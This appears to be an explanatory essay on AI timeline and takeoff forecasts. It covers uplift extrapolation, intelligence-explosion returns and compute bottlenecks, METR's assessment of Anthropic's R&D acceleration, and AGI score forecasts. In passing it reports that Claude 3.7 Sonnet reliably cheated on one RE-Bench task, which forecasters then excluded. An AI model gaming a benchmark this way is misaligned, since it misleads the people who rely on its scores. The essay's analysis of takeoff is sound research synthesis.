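In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a missing delay to the model. When researchers find a better way to train AI, the company doesn't have a better AI until it has trained one. The model now simulates those training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised the estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how far the best researchers surpass the median, which makes such takeoffs more likely.

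The August version can estimate the Automated Coder's date from coding uplift or company revenue as well as from time horizons. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But all three use the same model of the loop, so their agreement is no evidence that this model is right.

### A forecast from three numbers

Lifland and colleagues also offer a much simpler forecast that needs only today's coding uplift, its growth rate, and the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. If uplift is U today, the threshold is V, and the excess doubles every d months, the wait is

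T = d × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures that Lifland and colleagues discuss.

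| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32x | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The 1.2x figure is the top of a range from a METR study. METR thinks the range is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x figure is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. Choosing between them moves the forecast date by about 20 months. The threshold matters much less, since even the full model's figure of 32x adds under four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where forecasters disagree far more about the threshold.

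The growth rate is harder to establish. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, this distorts only the starting point and not the growth rate.

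The formula has no feedback loop, because a higher uplift does not shorten the next doubling. The full model adds this effect, along with limits on computing power and staff. In the full model, uplift grows faster than exponentially as the last coding tasks become automatable. After further adjustments based on judgement, the August medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

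### When the loop keeps itself going

Once AI can do all the research, the question is whether software can keep improving at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so that research input rises in step with software. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the company has twice as many researchers to do it. The time each doubling takes, as a fraction of the previous one, is therefore

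b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, b is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.7, b is 1.35, so each takes 35% longer. The next table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
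| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1 year 8 months |

The takeoff model for *AI 2027* used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different stages, which make each doubling 36% and 22% shorter than the last, respectively. In the December 2025 model, by contrast, each doubling took 20% longer than the last with median settings and taste as the only thing improving. Doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, an outcome that the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

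Most of the change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which the group based on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. *TasteVal* (2026), an early test of taste itself, compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research and expresses the value of their taste as a multiplier on computing power. Since GPT-5.2, that multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points (95% interval: 3.1 to 8.8) on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Using this result in a takeoff model requires assuming that taste improves as fast in real frontier research as it does on the test.

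A takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep adding chips. Lifland's simulations in December 2025 gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these probabilities to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and growing the wider economy. Even the August version may have underestimated how much AI speeds up its own development. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to infer a speedup that had a probability of less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

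In his 2023 takeoff model, Tom Davidson divided AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to get from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and the remaining distance shrinks faster. According to Lifland and colleagues, a newer toy model of Davidson's gives superintelligence in about a year, which they take to imply a Superhuman AI Researcher sometime in 2027. But this result is conditional on a software-only singularity, in which software progress accelerates without more chips, so it doesn't help to establish whether r is high enough for one to happen.

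One problem with r is that it treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A company that improves only efficiency gets a vast amount of automated work but has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while one that improves only capability spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

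Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own r, and both values must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Tadepalli uses METR's time-horizon trend to estimate an r of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sustained itself in 49% of simulations. This figure is close to half mainly because the rate of efficiency progress is so uncertain, with published estimates differing by a factor of ten. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of it for either purpose would make the loop less likely to sustain itself.

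Cunningham and colleagues look for signs that the loop is already self-sustaining. They estimate that each additional ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. The estimate uses two figures:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so a doubling of one has gone with a doubling of the other.
- Multiplying training computation by e, about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The threshold is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per point.

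They compare this with Anthropic's models, which gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI went from giving no speedup to giving the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, each point increased the speedup by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research as a whole speeds up by less than people's own work does. On these numbers, the loop has not been strong enough to sustain itself.

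That conclusion is fragile, though. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has probably been adding more as models improve. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are progressing. They use threefold a year but also list a newer estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. Using tenfold in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% average.

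### Could computing power hold everything back?

The main objection to a fast takeoff is that some parts of research won't speed up. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, research would go only five times faster. The slow part could be work that AI can't yet do, or it could be experiments, which need a certain amount of computation however clever the researchers are.

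This arithmetic assumes that the company keeps doing research in the same way. With far more labour, it could plan its experiments more carefully or answer the same questions with smaller ones. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, an elasticity of 2 means that a company uses 2% more computing power per worker. When the elasticity is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, a shortage of computing power limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

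Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the staff, wages and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58, which makes labour a very good substitute for it. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

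The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, while the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. If the first estimate is right, a software-only explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough. If the second is right, it can happen only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

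Both estimates are uncertain. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

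Eth and Davidson (2025) reply to this objection in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by pointing out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could run them faster and faster on the same chips. A tenfold gain in efficiency allows ten times as many experiments on models of today's ability, but no more at the frontier, because the same gain goes into the frontier model and the experiments have to keep up with it. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from models well below the frontier. Lifland adds that a company with an enormous amount of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power.

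The AI Futures Model avoids the bottleneck in another way. It treats coding labour and computing power as slight complements, with an elasticity of about 0.87, so extra coders eventually stop helping. But it multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, so better taste can keep raising research effort even if the number of experiments is fixed. Someone who accepts Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could still expect a taste-only singularity if they believe AI can keep getting more out of each experiment, well beyond what the best people manage. There is little evidence about this, because nobody has observed taste far above the human range.

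Training may also need more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Some new algorithms may therefore be of little use until a company can train on a larger scale. In the extreme case, AI would stop improving if the stock of chips stayed fixed, however good the algorithms became. AI could still help by earning money to buy more chips, but building chips and data centres takes longer than changing software.

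In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns to AI software research are high enough for acceleration. They think the data are too weak and the models too doubtful to settle the matter, and call for targeted experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring almost as much progress as doubling both, computing power is not much of a bottleneck.

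## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

Models of the feedback loop need a figure for how much AI contributes to AI research now. For most of 2026, outsiders had to infer it from public benchmarks and from what AI companies' employees said about their own work. In November, METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and headcount, staff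 surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7x in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The newsletter thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

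The confidence interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1x, almost no acceleration, to 2.9x. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the 1.9x acceleration isn't real.

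Todd raised a related doubt in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make six months of progress in two months. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index, so it might just have been catching up, or it might have made an unusually large increase in training computation that it couldn't repeat. METR is now confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration since October 2025. It still lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

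METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. Most METR staff on the project came to this view, though they had expected diminishing returns to make a clear acceleration unlikely. Some disagreement remains.

The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because a computer program or a language model can grade them automatically, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google gives some reason to expect this. But METR also notes that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, which would make 1.9x an underestimate.

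### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The increase over the old pace is 0.9, so the part due to AI is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the AI-attributable acceleration is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues also conclude that METR's estimates imply 1.7x. The result hardly changes if the different causes multiply instead of adding up, since 1.9 to the power 0.8 is 1.67. Uncertainty about the two inputs matters far more:

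| Pace compared with the past | Half of the increase due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x | 3x |

The 1.7x compares today's pace with the past, so it doesn't measure how much Anthropic would slow down if it lost its AI tomorrow. By the same arithmetic, the other causes alone would give a pace of 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18, and today's pace of 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. But this calculation counts some help that AI was already giving researchers before October 2025 as part of the normal pace.

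AI still contributes mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to Scripps News. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

METR also considered algorithms, data, and computing power for both training and experiments, and saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments will soon hold research back. But METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

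### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways. The 80% figure is especially hard for outsiders to assess, because they can tell from a benchmark trend that progress got faster but not why.

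Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

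Anthropic's earlier statements are a reason to want that analysis in detail. Its public risk report in August described a speedup from AI that was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. It adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

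METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and thinks the public document understated the acceleration overall.

### How much faster do individuals work?

Experiments on individual developers have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, METR had open-source developers work on real issues from their projects and randomly chose which issues they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower (Kwa, 2026). METR's February 2026 update estimated a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low. By the middle of the year, developers disliked working without AI so much that METR could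 no longer run this kind of experiment.

Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the 2025 experiment showed to be poor. In a separate survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents reported a median speedup of 3x but an increase in the value of their work of only 1.4x to 2x. The two can differ because someone who produces three times as many charts may not have learned three times as much. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

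Anthropic's staff have reported larger and faster-growing gains. Todd cites a median of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and a geometric mean of 4x for Claude Mythos Preview in April. By October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that this was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

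METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, since employees answered with little effort and an individual's speedup can't be taken as the company's. Todd adds that the April survey was informal and overrepresented the people who use AI most. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true 4x gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI and without getting tired. The gain would have to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thinks a true 4x is very unlikely and, according to Todd, estimates the real gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6x.

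The amount of code that people produce is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa, who works at METR, estimates how large the real gain might be. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic model gives

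U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.8

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that used to go on coding, and U is the increase in a researcher's total output.

This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, an eightfold increase in code implies that AI makes an hour of coding 23 times as productive. Researchers then spend most of their time on other work, and U is 2.75. If they are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, AI makes an hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive, but researchers spend 83% of their time on it, and U is 2.9.

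The estimate depends much more on the value of the extra code. In the early-2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per issue when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, the real increase is 4.4x, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives a U of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5x but stresses that others at METR disagree.

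### From faster people to faster progress

These figures for individuals aren't directly comparable to METR's 1.7x. Research speeds up by less than individual researchers do, and AI progress speeds up by even less, because much of that progress comes from training with more computation.

Kwa cites a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power is fixed, a 4x labour speedup makes research go roughly 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast.

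The second step can use Todd's growth rates from early 2025, when training computation was growing fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits an index like AECI, algorithms account for 44% of progress and computation for 56%. If AI makes research k times as fast and computation keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress is 0.56 + 0.44k times as fast as before.

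| Evidence | Individual speedup | Pace of research | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developer experiment, top of the range | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.05x |
| Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| Kwa's estimate from code output | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April | 4x | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October | 12x | 3.9x | 2.3x |

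For AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, research would have to go about 2.6 times as fast, and researchers would have to work nearly six times as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7x speedup in overall progress is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, as a newer estimate suggests, researchers would have to work about four times as fast.

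METR's conclusion about Anthropic is therefore hard to reconcile with the lower estimates of individual speedup, at least if those still hold. They conflict partly because Kwa used data from the spring, while METR's assessment describes October, by which time there were several stronger models. Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which thezvi reports was that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x, also looks too low.

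But a benchmark index can speed up for reasons other than AI's help, such as a successful new training method or more effort on the skills the benchmarks measure. If AI caused only half of the increase, its contribution would be 1.45x, which would require a labour speedup of a little under 4x on the table's assumptions. The formula may also miss gains in research taste.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

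*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI released later in November, offers a different kind of evidence. The paper, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well the company's base models predict text they didn't see in training, in this case OpenAI's own code. The measure is the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word or fragment that comes next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a recent model that began producing major mathematical results had about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, the typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

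OpenAI's record shows a steep acceleration in 2026, but it follows a slow period. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved enormously in between, mostly through reasoning training, which the loss doesn't capture. Leaving out those gains makes the earlier rate look low and the recent one very fast by comparison.

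The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the acceleration.

OpenAI attributes the fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part" to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. METR's guess of 80% for Anthropic is very different, but both accounts could be right, because the two companies may use AI differently and pretraining is only one part of development. The steep fall in loss is not a measure of how much AI has helped, and the 80% may not apply to the whole industry.

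## How is a list of blockers turned into a number of years?

Two forecasts from 2025 turn a list of blockers into a date. One scores AI on ten human abilities and estimates when AI will gain the missing points. The other is the benchmarks-and-gaps model behind *AI 2027*.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. It leaves out physical abilities and assigns ten points to each of the ten that remain.

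Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the score to make a forecast. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three classes. Ordinary engineering makes steady, incremental gains. A standard breakthrough is about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers (the basis of today's language models) did. The table combines the scores with their view of the kind of advance needed to close each gap.

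| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 | What the missing points need |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | already strong |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | nothing |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | nothing |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | ordinary engineering |
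| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | ordinary engineering |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 fell 43 points short. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to make up 32 of those points. They thought only long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, needed a breakthrough, and that nothing needed a paradigm shift.

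The evidence behind these judgements is uneven. On part of a spatial reasoning benchmark called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. At that pace, AI would reach the human average about ten months after GPT-5's result, so "ordinary engineering" is a reasonable label. But on a test of whether videos are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, so there was no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott still class this gap as ordinary engineering because general progress tends to raise many scores at once.

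Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These are judgements, and Khoja published no calculation that gets from the three classes to the dates. A straight-line extrapolation happens to give a similar date. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would pass 95% around September 2028. But a third of the increase came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and the score for long-term memory storage didn't change.

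Khoja's two probabilities imply that the chance of a model passing the 95% threshold is about 20% per year until the end of 2028, then about 37% per year in 2029 and 2030 if none has passed it by then. A rising yearly chance makes sense if several things have to happen first. Todd, by contrast, expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall after about 2030.

### Newer evidence on the score

There seems to be no newer official total. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their original table. The definition has no automatic test, so a person has to grade the tasks it describes. Updating the total therefore takes work, and two graders could reach different answers. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September didn't settle the matter. AGI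 Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman both suggested AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition or a test.

Newer results exist for one of the listed gaps, abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra also used about half as many actions per level as people did.

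ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of the real world. For forecasting, the speed of the change matters more. A gap that looked almost untouched in spring had largely closed by autumn, and nobody could have predicted that by extrapolating from scores below 1%. A zero for long-term memory storage is therefore poor evidence that the memory gap will last for many years, and no evidence that it will close soon.

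### Average score or weakest link?

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with 90% overall but nothing for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend reporting the full profile of scores along with the total. Khoja's 95% threshold mostly avoids this problem, because a model that can lose only five points in total must get at least half marks for every ability. The threshold also makes the forecast depend on the memory breakthrough, because ordinary engineering alone could take GPT-5's successors to 90% at most.

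*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a stricter rule. It also divides cognition into ten faculties, though not the same ten, and one of its suggested levels requires scoring above the median person on all of them. A higher level requires the 99th percentile on all ten. Under a rule like this, the date depends on when the last faculty reaches the required score, so faster progress on the others doesn't bring it forward.

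A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, falls between the two rules. GPT-5's is zero because it scores zero on long-term memory storage. A single point there would raise its ordinary average from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean from zero to 49%. A forecaster can therefore make the same model look more than halfway to AGI, or nowhere near it, by choosing how to combine the scores.

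Whether to average an AI's abilities or go by its weakest one depends on whether the AI can work around its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is using web search to make up for unreliable recall. Another is putting a whole codebase into a model's working memory because the model can't learn it permanently. They think this second workaround is expensive and fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. An average may therefore be a decent guide to jobs that take an hour, but the weakest ability matters more for jobs that take months.

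### Adding months for each gap

The benchmarks-and-gaps model covers only coding for AI research, so it can leave out most of the ten abilities. Lifland and Jurkovic began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They dropped two of the seven tasks, one because an AI could succeed on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 with repeated attempts. The model's starting point is the date when AI reaches 1.5, roughly the score Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best person could achieve.

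They then described a series of milestones between that score and a superhuman coder. Each milestone adds a requirement to those of the previous one, so an AI has to pass them in order. The forecasters estimated how many months it would take to get from each milestone to the next at the 2024 rate of progress. Two forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | What the AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
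|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tasks of about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Code files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
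| Cost and speed | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians, in months | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's estimate for feedback loops shows how the forecasters arrived at such numbers. RE-Bench lets an AI make many attempts and keep the one with the best score. Lifland guessed that an AI would need 1 to 18 months of progress to manage without this, and that this progress would cover only 5–50% of the distance to work that is very hard to evaluate, so the full gap would be 2 to 20 times as large. Lifland also guessed that earlier milestones would already have closed 50–90% of the full gap, leaving 10–50%. Multiplying the three ranges (1–18 months, 2–20 and 10–50%) gives an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6.

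The interval is so lopsided that its average is about 21 months, more than three times the median. The bottom row of the table therefore underestimates the total, because any of the seven gaps could involve a long delay. The forecasters' simulation accounts for this by drawing a value for each gap and adding them up.

The simulation then shortens the total because AI speeds up research as it improves. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal found that Lifland's median would have been about four years later without this step. The assumed feedback loop affected the date more than most of the gaps did. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research, and the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland later found a mistake in the reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have raised the estimate for cost and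 speed from about 7 months to between 9 and 22 months.

### The dispute over the benchmark step

To estimate when AI would reach 1.5 on RE-Bench, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got a date in 2026. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling, and titotal objected that they had guessed the ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI already close to it. Lifland and Jurkovic had tried ceilings from about 1.75 to 2.25, which moved the date by only about half a year in either direction, but with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5.

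The simulation used date ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, not the fitted curve. The curve's 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027, while Jurkovic's started in August 2025 and Lifland's extended to January 2031. titotal also saw no reason to start from a future benchmark score. METR had already measured AI's current time horizon and how fast it was growing, but the forecasters had to guess what both would be when AI reached that score.

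The AI Futures Project defended its use of judgement by saying that it had based the ceiling on METR's estimates of the highest possible scores and on what people had already achieved. This only partly answers the criticism, because METR's estimates average 1.67, below the lowest ceiling the group tried. The group basically agreed with the larger objection, that the benchmark step had no point. It blamed time pressure and left the step out of its next model.

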